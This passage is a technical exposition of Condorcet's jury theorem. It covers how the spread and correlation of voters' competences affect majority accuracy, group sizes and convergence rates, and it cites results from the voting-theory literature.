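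| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.683 | 0.991 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.837 | 0.942 |

The fourth column can be estimated from the third. One voter's vote changes the majority decision only when the other four votes tie, which has probability 0.211 if each voter has competence 0.75. Raising all five competences by one percentage point therefore raises accuracy by about 5 × 0.211, or 1.05 points. Multiplying the 0.065 in the third column by 1.05 gives 0.068, a little below the exact 0.071.

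Majority accuracy varies less between groups as they grow, partly because mean competence varies less and partly because accuracy has less room to vary once it is close to 1. For groups of 25 voters with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, the standard deviation of majority accuracy is about half a percentage point.

A client who consults a new panel for a single decision has a 0.896 chance of getting the right answer, whichever of the three intervals the competences are drawn from. The width of the interval matters more to a client who appoints one panel for a hundred decisions, because the members' competences stay the same throughout and the average over all panels can be a poor guide to that panel's accuracy. Of the two example panels from the widest interval, the first would make about 18 mistakes and the second about 3.

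### Why spread doesn't raise the average

These results are consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, by which an unequal group is usually more accurate than an equal group with the same mean. The inequality holds the mean fixed, but when competences are drawn at random, the mean varies from group to group. A wider interval increases both the spread within groups, which improves accuracy, and the variation in their means, which reduces it.

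Random variation in groups' mean competence lowers average accuracy across groups. Arrhenius and Markström note that for equal voters the curve of accuracy against competence is concave above one half, so each further gain in competence adds less accuracy than the one before. A group whose mean is below the midpoint therefore loses more accuracy than a group equally far above it gains.

A small case shows that the two effects are equally large. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each voter's competence at 0.5 or 1, so the mean is still 0.75. Three voters can then form four kinds of group. The last column shows how accurate each group would be if all three members had the group's mean competence.

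| Members with competence 1 | Probability | Mean competence | Majority accuracy | Accuracy of equal voters with that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.813 |

Three voters who each have a competence of 0.75 have a majority accuracy of 0.844. If the group's mean competence varies but its members stay equal to one another, average accuracy falls by 3.1 percentage points, to 0.813. Letting the members differ as well raises it back to 0.844. For five voters drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, each effect is about 1.1 points, and the two again cancel exactly because average accuracy equals that of a group whose members are all at the interval's midpoint.

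The same cancellation appears in the variance of the number of right votes. A single draw has variance *v* = (*b* − *a*)²/12. In a group whose competences are known, the variance of the count is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the members. Over all drawn groups, this averages *nm*(1 − *m*) − *nv*, which is *nv* less than for equal voters at the midpoint. But the expected count also varies between groups, with variance *nv*, so the total variance is *nm*(1 − *m*), the same as for equal voters.

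A modeller who stops the mean from varying will therefore get a different answer. This can easily happen by accident if the modeller fills the interval with evenly spaced values, which look representative, instead of drawing them. For five voters on the interval 0.5 to 1, the evenly spaced profile (0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95) has a majority accuracy of 0.911, one and a half percentage points above the average for drawn groups. The higher figure is correct for a panel deliberately balanced to have one member from each fifth of the range, and the lower figure is correct for a panel assembled at random.

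### Running and reporting a simulation

Since the formula gives average accuracy, the main reason to simulate separate draws is to see how much accuracy varies between groups. The four-step procedure at the start can't show this, because it records only whether each group was right in a single vote. A better version replaces the second and third steps with an exact calculation of each group's majority accuracy, built up one voter at a time. A histogram can then show the results.

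This version is also less noisy because it removes the randomness of individual votes. For five voters with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, about 5,400 groups give as precise an estimate of average accuracy as 100,000 runs of the original procedure.

A report of such a simulation should give the interval's midpoint and width, and the number of runs. Readers can use the midpoint to check the average accuracy against the binomial formula, and the number of runs to calculate the standard error. If the average and the formula differ by more than a few standard errors, the code has a mistake or the draws aren't independent. The report should also say how much accuracy varies across groups, using a measure such as the standard deviation or the accuracy that nine groups in ten exceed. Without one, readers can't distinguish the results for the intervals 0.5 to 1 and 0.7 to 0.8, which have the same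 midpoint and therefore the same expected average accuracy.

The tie rule belongs in the report whenever group sizes are even, since counting ties as failures makes those groups look worse.

Readers also need to know whether the modeller redrew the competences as the group grew. The modeller can draw a fresh group for each size, or draw one long list of voters and add them in order. Averaged over many runs, both methods give the same curve, which rises with every two voters added if the midpoint of the interval is above one half. But a curve from a single list can fall at some sizes. If the first three voters have competence 0.9 and the next two have 0.6, accuracy falls when those two join, and a reader could mistake this for a general effect of group size.

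When there is only one list of voters, such as the members of a committee, choosing at random who joins removes the problem. Berend and Sapir prove that if everyone in a fixed pool is better than a coin toss, a randomly chosen subcommittee becomes more accurate with each step from one odd size to the next. In the pool of five just described, a random member is right with probability 0.78, a majority of three random members with probability 0.886, and a majority of all five with probability 0.943.

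## How many voters a given interval requires

A modeller who has chosen a competence interval can work backwards from a target accuracy to a group size. With separate draws, average accuracy equals the accuracy of voters who all have the midpoint competence *m*, so the normal approximation for equal voters applies:

$$P_n\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(m-\frac12)}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}\right)$$

A standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 0.95. Setting the expression in brackets to 1.645 and solving for *n* gives the size needed for an average accuracy of 95%:

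$$n\approx 2.71\times\frac{m(1-m)}{(m-\frac12)^2}$$

For a 99% target, the multiplier is 5.41 instead of 2.71. The table compares this rule's estimate with the size of the smallest odd group that reaches the target under the exact binomial formula.

| Interval | Midpoint | 95%, rule | 95%, exact | 99%, rule | 99%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 268 | 269 | 536 | 539 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 65 | 67 | 130 | 133 |
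| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 | 27 | 29 | 55 | 57 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 |

The rule underestimates the number of voters needed by up to three, partly because the distribution of correct votes has a longer tail toward low counts than a normal curve. The error hardly matters for a group of 500, but the exact calculation is worth running for a small committee.

Halving the midpoint's distance from one half roughly quadruples the number of voters required, because the rule squares that distance. At a midpoint of 0.51, 95% accuracy requires about 6,800 voters.

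These group sizes guarantee only the average accuracy. For nine voters with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, majority accuracy averages 0.951, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The sizes also assume that each voter's competence is drawn separately. If a single draw sets everyone's competence, accuracy converges much more slowly, if at all.

### How fast the error shrinks

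The formula for the gain from two extra voters shows what happens in larger groups. Dividing the gain from *n* + 2 to *n* + 4 voters by the gain from *n* to *n* + 2 gives

$$4m(1-m)\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}$$

The fraction on the right soon approaches 1, so each gain is nearly 4*m*(1 − *m*) times the one before. If *m* is above one half, accuracy tends to 1, so the average error (1 minus average accuracy) is the sum of all the remaining gains. Adding two voters therefore multiplies the error by about 4*m*(1 − *m*), or 2√(*m*(1 − *m*)) per voter. The per-voter factor is 0.866 for the interval 0.5 to 1, 0.980 for 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.995 for 0.5 to 0.6.

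Such a factor can be expressed as a rate, which is minus its natural logarithm. The rate for the interval from 0.5 to 1 is 0.144 per voter, so the average error falls roughly like *e*^(−0.144*n*).

Dividing the logarithm of 1/ε by the rate, where ε is the acceptable error, gives another estimate of the number of voters needed. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, give a rule of this form for projects in which many paid workers label the same items. The rule is accurate only in the limit of large *n*, because it ignores the factors that change more slowly with *n*. For the interval 0.5 to 1 and an error of 5%, it gives 21 voters when nine are enough. For an error of one in a million, it gives 97 when the exact number is 79. Rates are better suited to comparing large groups than to choosing the size of a small one.

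### The average and the typical group

The rate of 0.144 applies to the error averaged over all groups. A *typical group*, a large one whose competences are spread over the interval as the distribution predicts, does better.

To find its rate, let *R* and *W* be the numbers of right and wrong votes, and pick any number *t* between 0 and 1. The quantity *t*^(*R*−*W*) is at least 1 when the majority is wrong, and it is positive otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability that the majority is wrong. Each right vote multiplies it by *t* and each wrong vote by 1/*t*, so under independence

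$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong})\ \le\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i t+\frac{1-p_i}{t}\right]$$

The most useful *t* is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. If every voter has competence *p*, that is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and each factor becomes 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), as before. Gao and colleagues prove that this bound, at the best *t*, also gives the true rate when competences differ:

$$\text{rate}=-\min_{0<t\le1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left[p_i t+\frac{1-p_i}{t}\right]$$

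In a typical group drawn from 0.5 to 1, the competences fill the interval evenly, so the average over voters becomes an average over the interval. With *A* = (*t* + 1/*t*)/2, that average works out as

$$\frac{A\ln A-t\ln t}{A-t}-1$$

Its minimum is −0.167, where *t* is about 0.52, so the typical group's rate is 0.167 per voter. The theorem doesn't cover competences arbitrarily close to 1, but capping them all at 0.999 leaves the rate at 0.167. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) proves a related limit theorem for right-or-wrong trials whose probabilities are themselves random.

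The small difference between 0.144 and 0.167 matters more as the number of voters grows. With 25 voters, the average error is 0.0034, and a group spread evenly over the interval is wrong about half as often. With 101 voters, the average error is about one in 30 million, and the evenly spread group is wrong about a tenth as often.

The gap comes from unlucky draws of voters. A large group that gets a question wrong nearly always does so narrowly, with about half its members right. When competence is drawn from 0.5 to 1, the voters who get a given question right have an average competence of 0.778, and those who get it wrong average 0.667. A group that fails therefore tends to have a mean competence of about 0.722, below the expected 0.75. With 101 voters, that shortfall is about two standard deviations. With 1,001 voters it is about six, which happens in about one draw in two billion, yet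 such groups account for most of the average error.

Physicists see the same effect in disordered materials. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) explains that when a quantity grows or shrinks exponentially with the size of a system, rare cases can dominate its average without affecting its typical value. In voting, the typical group's error shrinks at least as fast as the average error, whatever the interval, because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The two rates are nearly equal in narrow intervals, and for 0.5 to 0.6 they differ by less than half a per cent.

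The average error is still the right figure for a single question put to a newly drawn group. For a large group already appointed, the typical error rate is a better guide, and the members' own competences are better still if they are known.

### A comparison that needs the whole profile

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows how a rate calculated from the mean can mislead. It considers a user who puts the same question to several AI models and sees all the answers. As the number of models grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, but the user also becomes more likely to see a split, defined as at least two votes on each side. Both probabilities tend to 1, and the paper compares how fast they do so.

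If advisers are equally competent, each being right with probability *p*, every additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). It multiplies the chance of seeing no split by *p*, because the most likely way to avoid a split is for nearly everybody to be right. The two factors are equal when *p* is 0.8. When *p* is lower, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at 14 advisers when *p* is 0.7 and at six when *p* is 0.6.

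If half the advisers have competence 0.999 and the other half 0.55, the mean is about 0.77, and the rule for equal advisers predicts that splits will become more likely than correct majorities as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues checked panels of up to 400 advisers and found that this never happened. Under the formula for unequal voters, the probability of a wrong majority falls at a rate of 0.365, faster than the probability of no split, which falls at 0.299. For equal advisers with the same mean, the order is reversed, with rates of 0.179 and 0.256. Because half the panel is almost always right, the majority is wrong only if nearly all the weak advisers are wrong, and there is no split only if nearly all of them are right, which is more likely at a competence of 0.55.

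### When each recruit is weaker than the last

So far the interval has stayed the same as the group grew. In practice an organiser may recruit the most competent people first and less competent ones later, so that mean competence falls towards one half.

Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, prove that the sufficient condition already given for large groups is also necessary in all practical cases. Accuracy tends to 1 only if mean competence stays above one half by a margin that shrinks, if at all, more slowly than 1/√*n*. A case is practical if some fixed share of the voters have competences at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1. Without that restriction, the only other way for accuracy to tend to 1 is for more than half of the voters to be infallible.

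Berend and Paroush give an example in which the *i*th voter's competence exceeds one half by 1/*i*^*h*, and show that accuracy tends to 1 as the number of voters grows if *h* is less than one half. The table uses the normal approximation for three such sequences of voters, with the excess scaled down so that the first voter's competence is 0.9.

| Competence of the *i*th voter | 1 voter | 101 voters | 10,001 voters | Limit |
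|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.4/*i*^(1/4) | 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.4/*i*^(1/2) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 + 0.4/*i* | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the expected lead and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, so accuracy levels off. In the last row, the first voter alone is far more accurate than the majority, even though every voter is right more than half the time.

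The condition also applies to competences drawn at random. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers draws whose expected competences exceed one half by a total that stays within a fixed multiple of √*n*. Apart from some special cases, majority accuracy then almost surely fails to tend to 1. The simplest example is an interval centred on one half, such as 0.3 to 0.7. The mean competence of a large group drawn from it will be slightly above or below one half by chance, but not far enough above to make the majority reliable.

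Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, argued that democracies have reason to restrict who votes, because people who are barely better than a coin toss can keep the majority from becoming reliable. The exact condition gives this argument much less support than it seems to need. If half the voters in a crowd toss coins and the other half have competence 0.6, the mean is 0.55 and the crowd's accuracy still tends to 1 as it grows. It needs about four times as many voters to reach the same accuracy as a crowd in which everyone has competence 0.6. Coin-tossers prevent convergence only if they make up nearly all of the crowd.

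### More voters or better ones

More voters can make up for lower competence, but many more may be needed, since majority decisions by 101 voters with competence 0.55 are about as accurate as those by 25 voters with competence 0.6. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, study this trade-off for committees whose members' competence falls as the committee grows, and give criteria and an algorithm for choosing the size.

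For a particular group there is an exact test of whether two more members would help. Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, state it in terms of odds, meaning *p*/(1 − *p*). Two recruits raise the accuracy of an odd-sized group if the product of their odds exceeds

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{group is right by one vote})}{\Pr(\text{group is wrong by one vote})}$$

and lower it if the product is smaller. In a group of equals this ratio is simply one member's odds, whatever the group's size. Members with competence 0.9 have odds of 9, so two equally good recruits need odds of at least 3 each, a competence of 0.75. That is why two voters at 0.6 made the group of three at 0.9 worse.

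Adding two voters can make a majority more accurate even if both are less competent than every existing member. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017) prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that, if all voters are better than chance, the pair improves accuracy whenever the product of their odds of being right exceeds the odds of the best existing member. In their example, two voters who are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.65 join a group whose members are all right with probability 0.7. The product of the pair's odds is 2.79 and each existing member's odds are 2.33, so the pair helps a group of any odd size. With three existing members, accuracy rises from 0.784 to 0.796.

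A single recruit to an odd-sized group can affect the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, so the standard for admitting one is higher. Feld and Grofman looked for a simple rule that a group such as an investment club could use to decide whether to admit someone. They found that a recruit who is better than the group's mean or median member can still lower its accuracy. A group with competences (0.5, 1, 1) is always right, and adding a voter at 0.9 lowers its accuracy to 0.975, although the group's mean is only 0.83. Adding a voter at 0.6 to (0.5, 0.5, 1), where the median is 0.5, lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.725.

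If nobody's competence is below one half, adding a recruit who is more accurate than the group's majority improves the group's accuracy. A majority with a one-vote lead is less reliable than the group is overall, so a recruit who beats the group's overall accuracy is also more reliable than the majority in those cases. This condition is stricter than necessary. If the members are equally competent, the recruit only has to be more competent than a single member. If the group has an even number of members, any recruit with competence above one half helps, because the new vote matters only when the others tie.

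The investor thinking of joining has an easier decision. If nobody's competence is below one half, the enlarged club will be more accurate than the investor alone whenever its mean competence, median competence or majority accuracy exceeds the investor's own competence. All of these guarantees fail once some members are worse than chance. When Feld and Grofman merge the group (0, 0.76, 0.76) with an identical group, majority accuracy falls from 0.578 to 0.544.

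An organiser who can rank everyone in a pool can admit the best first and stop when the test fails. In the evenly spaced pool (0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95), the organiser would stop at the best member, who alone is right with probability 0.95, while the best three reach 0.946 and all five reach 0.911. But Revel and colleagues show that in a large population with competences evenly spread from 0 to 1, the most accurate committee contains between 17% and 50% of the people, and they conjecture that the share is close to a quarter. People spread from 0.5 to 1 are the upper half of such a population, so for the standard interval the best committee would be roughly the better half of the pool, everyone above about 0.75. Leaving out the weaker half makes the error rate fall faster as the pool grows, raising its exponent from 0.167 to 0.225 per person in the pool.

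Following that advice requires knowing which voters are in the better half. An organiser who doesn't know, and so chooses at random, still gains from a larger committee.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Competence also depends on how long people can study the question, and when total study time is fixed, adding voters leaves less time for each. Arrhenius and Markström model this tradeoff with voters who start at a competence of 0.5 and gain competence in proportion to the time they spend, until they reach 1. The total time *T* can go to one voter or be split equally among *n* voters, giving each *T*/*n*.

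If everyone learns at the same speed, a single voter does better than a group of three until the time budget is large enough for all three to become infallible. When competence is near one half, each percentage point the members gain adds 1.5 points to the group's accuracy. But each member has a third of the time and so gains a third as much, so the group improves half as fast as the single voter. The group therefore does better only if its members learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, perhaps by sharing out the reading or explaining things to one another.

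If the group's members learn between two and three times as fast as the single voter, the group is more accurate when the budget is small and less accurate when it is larger. At 2.25 times, for example, the group is more accurate until the budget is large enough to raise a single voter's competence to 0.885. Above three times, the group is more accurate for every budget too small to make a single voter infallible.

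The speed needed to win with a small budget rises with the size of the group:

$$c_n^{*}=\frac{2^{\,n-1}}{\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{2}}$$

| Voters | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required learning speed, relative to one voter | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 3.66 | 4.06 | 12.6 |

Arrhenius and Markström conclude that a crowd is not wise merely because it is a crowd, and that its members have to communicate. This conclusion depends more than they acknowledge on starting voters at a competence of exactly 0.5, where they know nothing that a majority vote could combine. If three voters start at 0.6 instead, their majority is right with probability 0.648 before anyone has studied. With equal learning speeds, a single voter overtakes them only with enough time to reach about 0.69.

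A ceiling on learning also favours groups. In another of the paper's examples, no voter's competence can exceed two thirds, however long they study. One voter is then right with probability 0.667 at most, while a majority vote among three voters with enough time is right with probability 0.741. When the limit is a deadline rather than a budget, everyone can study for the whole period. If voters start from 0.5 and have little time, one voter has to learn 1.5 times as fast as the others to be more accurate than three of them voting by majority, and about 2.2 times as fast to be more accurate than seven.

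All these thresholds assume that members who study together still make their mistakes independently. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) instead lets jurors' votes become more alike as they learn. In the paper's baseline case, juries of three or five end up less accurate than a single learner, and only juries of seven or more can do better.

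## When competence varies by question or votes depend on one another

The calculations so far have assigned a competence to each voter, but competence can instead vary by question. A clear X-ray is easy for every radiologist on a panel, and one with a misleading shadow is hard for all of them. A modeller can represent this with the same competence interval by making a *shared draw*, which means drawing one competence for each question and applying it to every voter. In a simulation, the line that draws the competence moves from inside the loop over voters to just before it. This change can raise a group's error rate from almost zero to a third.

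### One interval, two answers

If each voter's competence is drawn separately and uniformly from the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, average accuracy is the same as if every voter had the midpoint competence, 0.55, so it tends to 1 as the group grows. If all voters instead share one draw for each question, Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately. A large group is then almost certainly right on questions where competence is above one half and almost certainly wrong where it is below. Two thirds of the interval lies above one half, so average accuracy tends to two thirds.

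| Voters | Separate draws, 0.4 to 0.7 | Shared draw, 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 11 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| 25 | 0.694 | 0.644 |
| 101 | 0.844 | 0.665 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.667 |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, show that as the group grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which competence exceeds one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. They also prove that accuracy never falls as the group grows if, for every positive *x*, a competence of ½ + *x* is at least as common as one of ½ − *x*. Every uniform distribution with a midpoint of one half or more meets this condition.

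When the condition fails, a larger group can do worse than a single member. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, voters have competence 0.99 on half the questions and 0.49 on the other half, so one voter is right with probability 0.74. A majority of three does very slightly better, but the probability falls to 0.71 with 101 voters and 0.63 with 1,001. It approaches one half as the group grows, because a very large group gets all the harder questions wrong.

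Under a shared draw, adding voters can't raise accuracy above a limit that depends on how hard the questions are. Dietrich and Spiekermann see this as a reason to value education and discussion before a vote, since both can make hard questions easier. In Condorcet's original model neither seems to matter much, because a large enough group almost always decides correctly even if each voter is barely better than chance.

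### How a shared draw slows convergence

The interval from 0.5 to 1 contains no competences below one half, so accuracy still tends to 1 under a shared draw, but much more slowly. In a large group nearly all the errors come from questions on which competence is only just above one half. On a question with competence ½ + *x*, where *x* is small, the normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong majority at Φ(−2*x*√*n*). The density of the draw is 2 throughout the interval, so

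$$\text{average error}\approx\int_0^\infty 2\,\Phi(-2x\sqrt n)\,dx=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty \Phi(-z)\,dz=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\approx\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}$$

There is also an exact formula for odd *n*. The average error is half the probability that *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin split evenly:

$$\text{average error}=\frac12\binom{n+1}{(n+1)/2}\,2^{-(n+1)}$$

For five voters this gives an error probability of 0.156, compared with 0.104 under separate draws. Reaching 95% accuracy under a shared draw takes about 64 voters, found by setting 0.4/√*n* equal to 0.05, and the exact formula gives 63 as the smallest odd group. Under separate draws, nine voters are enough. Halving the error takes four times as many voters under a shared draw, but only about five more under separate draws.

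A narrower interval that still starts at one half makes majorities less accurate, because competence is close to one half on a larger share of questions. With *n* voters and an interval of width *w*, the average error is about 0.2/(*w*√*n*). For the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, 95% accuracy therefore requires about 1,600 voters, compared with 269 when each voter's competence is drawn separately.

Raising the lower end of the interval above one half restores exponential convergence. If the interval starts at *a*, each extra voter multiplies the error on the hardest questions by about 2√(*a*(1 − *a*)). Errors on easier questions shrink faster, so in a large group almost all remaining errors come from questions near the lower end. The lower end therefore determines the overall rate, and for the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 the factor is 0.980 per voter. Under separate draws the midpoint determines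 the rate, and the factor is 0.866.

The table gives the smallest odd group that reaches each target.

| Interval | 95%, separate | 95%, shared | 99%, separate | 99%, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 45 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 | 63 | 19 | 1,591 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 269 | never | 539 | never |

The first three intervals have the same midpoint, so their differences in average accuracy come from their width. Width has a large effect under a shared draw, although it has none under separate draws. When draws are separate, the gain from differences between members exactly offsets the loss from variation in the group's mean competence. Under a shared draw, all members have the same competence, so only the loss remains.

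In practice, competence varies across both questions and people. Suppose the average competence on a question lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and each voter's competence is drawn independently from within 0.1 on either side of that average. For a newly drawn group of a given size, accuracy on each question depends only on that average, so overall accuracy depends only on how the average varies from question to question. The results for the shared draw from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore still hold, and 15 voters are enough for 95% accuracy.

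### Correlated votes

Under a shared draw, votes are independent once the competence for the question is known. For anyone who doesn't know it, they are correlated. If ten voters get a question wrong, it is probably a hard one, and the eleventh voter is more likely to get it wrong too. The covariance between two votes (counting a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0) equals the variance of the draw. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote gives the correlation:

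$$\rho=\frac{(b-a)^2/12}{m(1-m)}$$

The correlation between votes is 0.11 when competence ranges from 0.5 to 1, and 0.03 when it ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Even a correlation of 0.03 is enough to limit the majority's accuracy to two thirds, however many people vote.

The size of the correlation doesn't determine the ceiling, though. The interval from 0.6 to 0.9 has a slightly higher correlation, 0.04, and its accuracy tends to 1. Even the correlation and the mean together don't determine it. If competence is 0.45 on 19% of questions and 0.82 on the rest, the mean and the correlation are almost the same as for the interval from 0.5 to 1, but accuracy tends to 0.81 instead of 1. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) summarises a general point Serguei Kaniovski made in 2010, that different patterns of dependence can have the same pairwise correlations but very different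 majority accuracies.

The shared draw can also describe interchangeable voters, meaning voters for whom the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many are right. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a group of such voters can grow without limit, their votes behave exactly as if one competence had been drawn for each question. Krishna Ladha used this theorem in 1993 to prove a jury theorem for correlated votes, which Dietrich and Spiekermann extend. The calculation is the same whatever causes the correlation. De Finetti's theorem does not cover voters who all tend to disagree with one another, because a fixed negative correlation between every pair is impossible in a group that keeps growing.

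### How far to trust a verdict

Suppose every voter has the same known competence *q* and the prior odds are even. Once the votes are counted, the odds that the majority is right are (*q*/(1 − *q*)) raised to the power of the margin of victory, regardless of the group's size. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, find this suspicious. They compare a jury of ten that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 100 that votes 56 to 44. By this formula, the larger jury's verdict deserves more trust because its margin is 12 rather than 10.

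They object that the votes are also evidence about competence, since a closer vote suggests a harder case. They therefore assume that all jurors share one unknown competence, with every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely before the vote, and update on the result. The probability that the majority is wrong then equals the probability that *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin give more heads than the majority has votes. For the unanimous ten, that is the chance of eleven heads in a row, so the verdict is right with probability 0.9995. The split jury's verdict is right with probability 0.884.

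Under separate draws from the same interval, each vote would multiply the odds by 3, the odds for a voter with competence 0.75.

| Vote | Odds of being right, separate draws | Odds of being right, common unknown competence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 2,047 to 1 |
| 56 to 44 | 531,441 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |

Romeijn and Atkinson prove that if the margin stays fixed while the jury grows, the probability that the verdict is right falls towards one half. The probability tends to 1 if the margin stays a fixed share of the jury, or even if it only grows faster than some power of *n* with an exponent above one half, where *n* is the number of jurors.

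The mathematics is the same as for a shared draw from 0.5 to 1, but the interval has a different meaning. In a shared draw, it describes how competence varies across many questions, and a modeller can check it against past results. Romeijn and Atkinson's interval represents ignorance about one jury's competence on one question. It also rules out misleading evidence from the start. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7 instead, a 58 to 42 per cent split in a very large group gives no indication of which side is right, because competences of 0.58 and 0.42 are equally likely and either would produce that split. With a 65 to 35 split, the majority is almost certainly right, because a competence of 0.35 lies outside the interval.

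Unanimity has another possible explanation, which Romeijn and Atkinson acknowledge. The members of a small jury may agree because they have influenced one another.

### Common evidence and opinion leaders

Shared evidence undermines the independence of votes, even when voters don't communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists still read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too. Causes unrelated to the evidence, such as weather that gives them all headaches, would also make their votes dependent.

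Voters' errors become independent again if one holds all these common causes fixed and considers only this question and this evidence. But Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that one can then no longer safely assume that competence is above one half. Someone would have to know that the evidence on this question isn't misleading, which is hardly possible without knowing the answer. Over a broad class of questions, track records can show that voters are usually right, but then the common causes vary and votes are no longer independent. A modeller who takes competences from track records and multiplies them as if votes were independent is treating the common causes as varying in the first step and fixed in the second.

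The simplest model of a common cause is an opinion leader, which Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced in 1989. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently with competence *p*. If the leader's competence is also *p*, each voter is still right with probability *p* overall. But the leader's vote acts as a shared draw that sets every other voter's chance of being right to one of two values, *p* + π(1 − *p*) when the leader is right and (1 − π)*p* when the leader is wrong.

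Suppose *p* is 0.6 and voters copy the leader one time in ten (π = 0.1). Each voter is then right with probability 0.64 when the leader is right and 0.54 when the leader is wrong. Both exceed one half, so the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. If voters copy one time in five, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.48, and a large group is almost always wrong when the leader is. The majority's accuracy then peaks at about three quarters with around forty voters and falls back towards 0.6, the accuracy of the leader alone, as the group grows further. Accuracy stops tending to 1 when copying is frequent enough that (1 − π)*p* falls to one half, which for *p* = 0.6 means copying one time in six.

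Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, expresses this influence in standard statistical measures. When leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between two votes is π², so the threshold of one in six corresponds to a correlation of 0.028. If competences differ, the correlation varies from pair to pair, but the covariance is π²*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) for every pair, where *p̂* is the leader's competence. Covariance is therefore more convenient for measuring a leader's influence in mixed groups.

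### What average covariance guarantees

Ladha derived a lower limit on majority accuracy in 1992 that needs only the mean competence and the covariances between pairs of votes. Arrhenius and Markström state it in terms of totals. Dividing by the square of the group size gives a form that is easier to use when mean competence is above one half:

$$P_n\ \ge\ \frac{(\bar p-\frac12)^2}{(\bar p-\frac12)^2+\bar c}$$

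Here $\bar c$ is the average covariance over all ordered pairs of voters, including each voter paired with themselves. The self-pairs contribute the voters' variances, which together add at most 1/(4*n*) to the average.

The lower limit holds for every pattern of dependence with the given covariances, so it is often far below the true accuracy. In the example with the opinion leader, the limit for a large group is 0.81 when voters copy the leader one time in ten, while the true accuracy is 1. When they copy the leader one time in five, the limit is 0.51 and the true accuracy is 0.6.

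Negative covariances lower $\bar c$ and raise the guarantee. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority, chosen at random, is right on every question, so the group never makes a wrong decision even though its mean competence is barely above one half. Ladha's limit is 1 in this case, because the number of right votes never varies and $\bar c$ is therefore zero. Arrhenius and Markström incorrectly say that the limit tends to 0.

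The formula also implies that, even when votes are dependent, accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows if mean competence stays a fixed distance above one half and $\bar c$ shrinks to zero. In 2017, Marcus Pivato built a general theory on this condition, and his theory is the main reply to pessimism about correlated voters. According to Braha and de Aguiar, he shows that social networks can meet the condition if correlations are mostly local, and that groups that deliberate can meet it if nobody has too much influence.

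Correlation makes the share of right votes vary much more when it holds between all voters than when it holds only between neighbours. Suppose 1,800 equally competent voters stand in a ring, and each one's vote has a correlation of 0.1 with the votes of the eight nearest neighbours and none with anyone else's. The share of right votes then varies as much as it would among 1,000 independent voters. If every pair among the 1,800 has a correlation of 0.1, the share varies as much as it would among ten independent voters.

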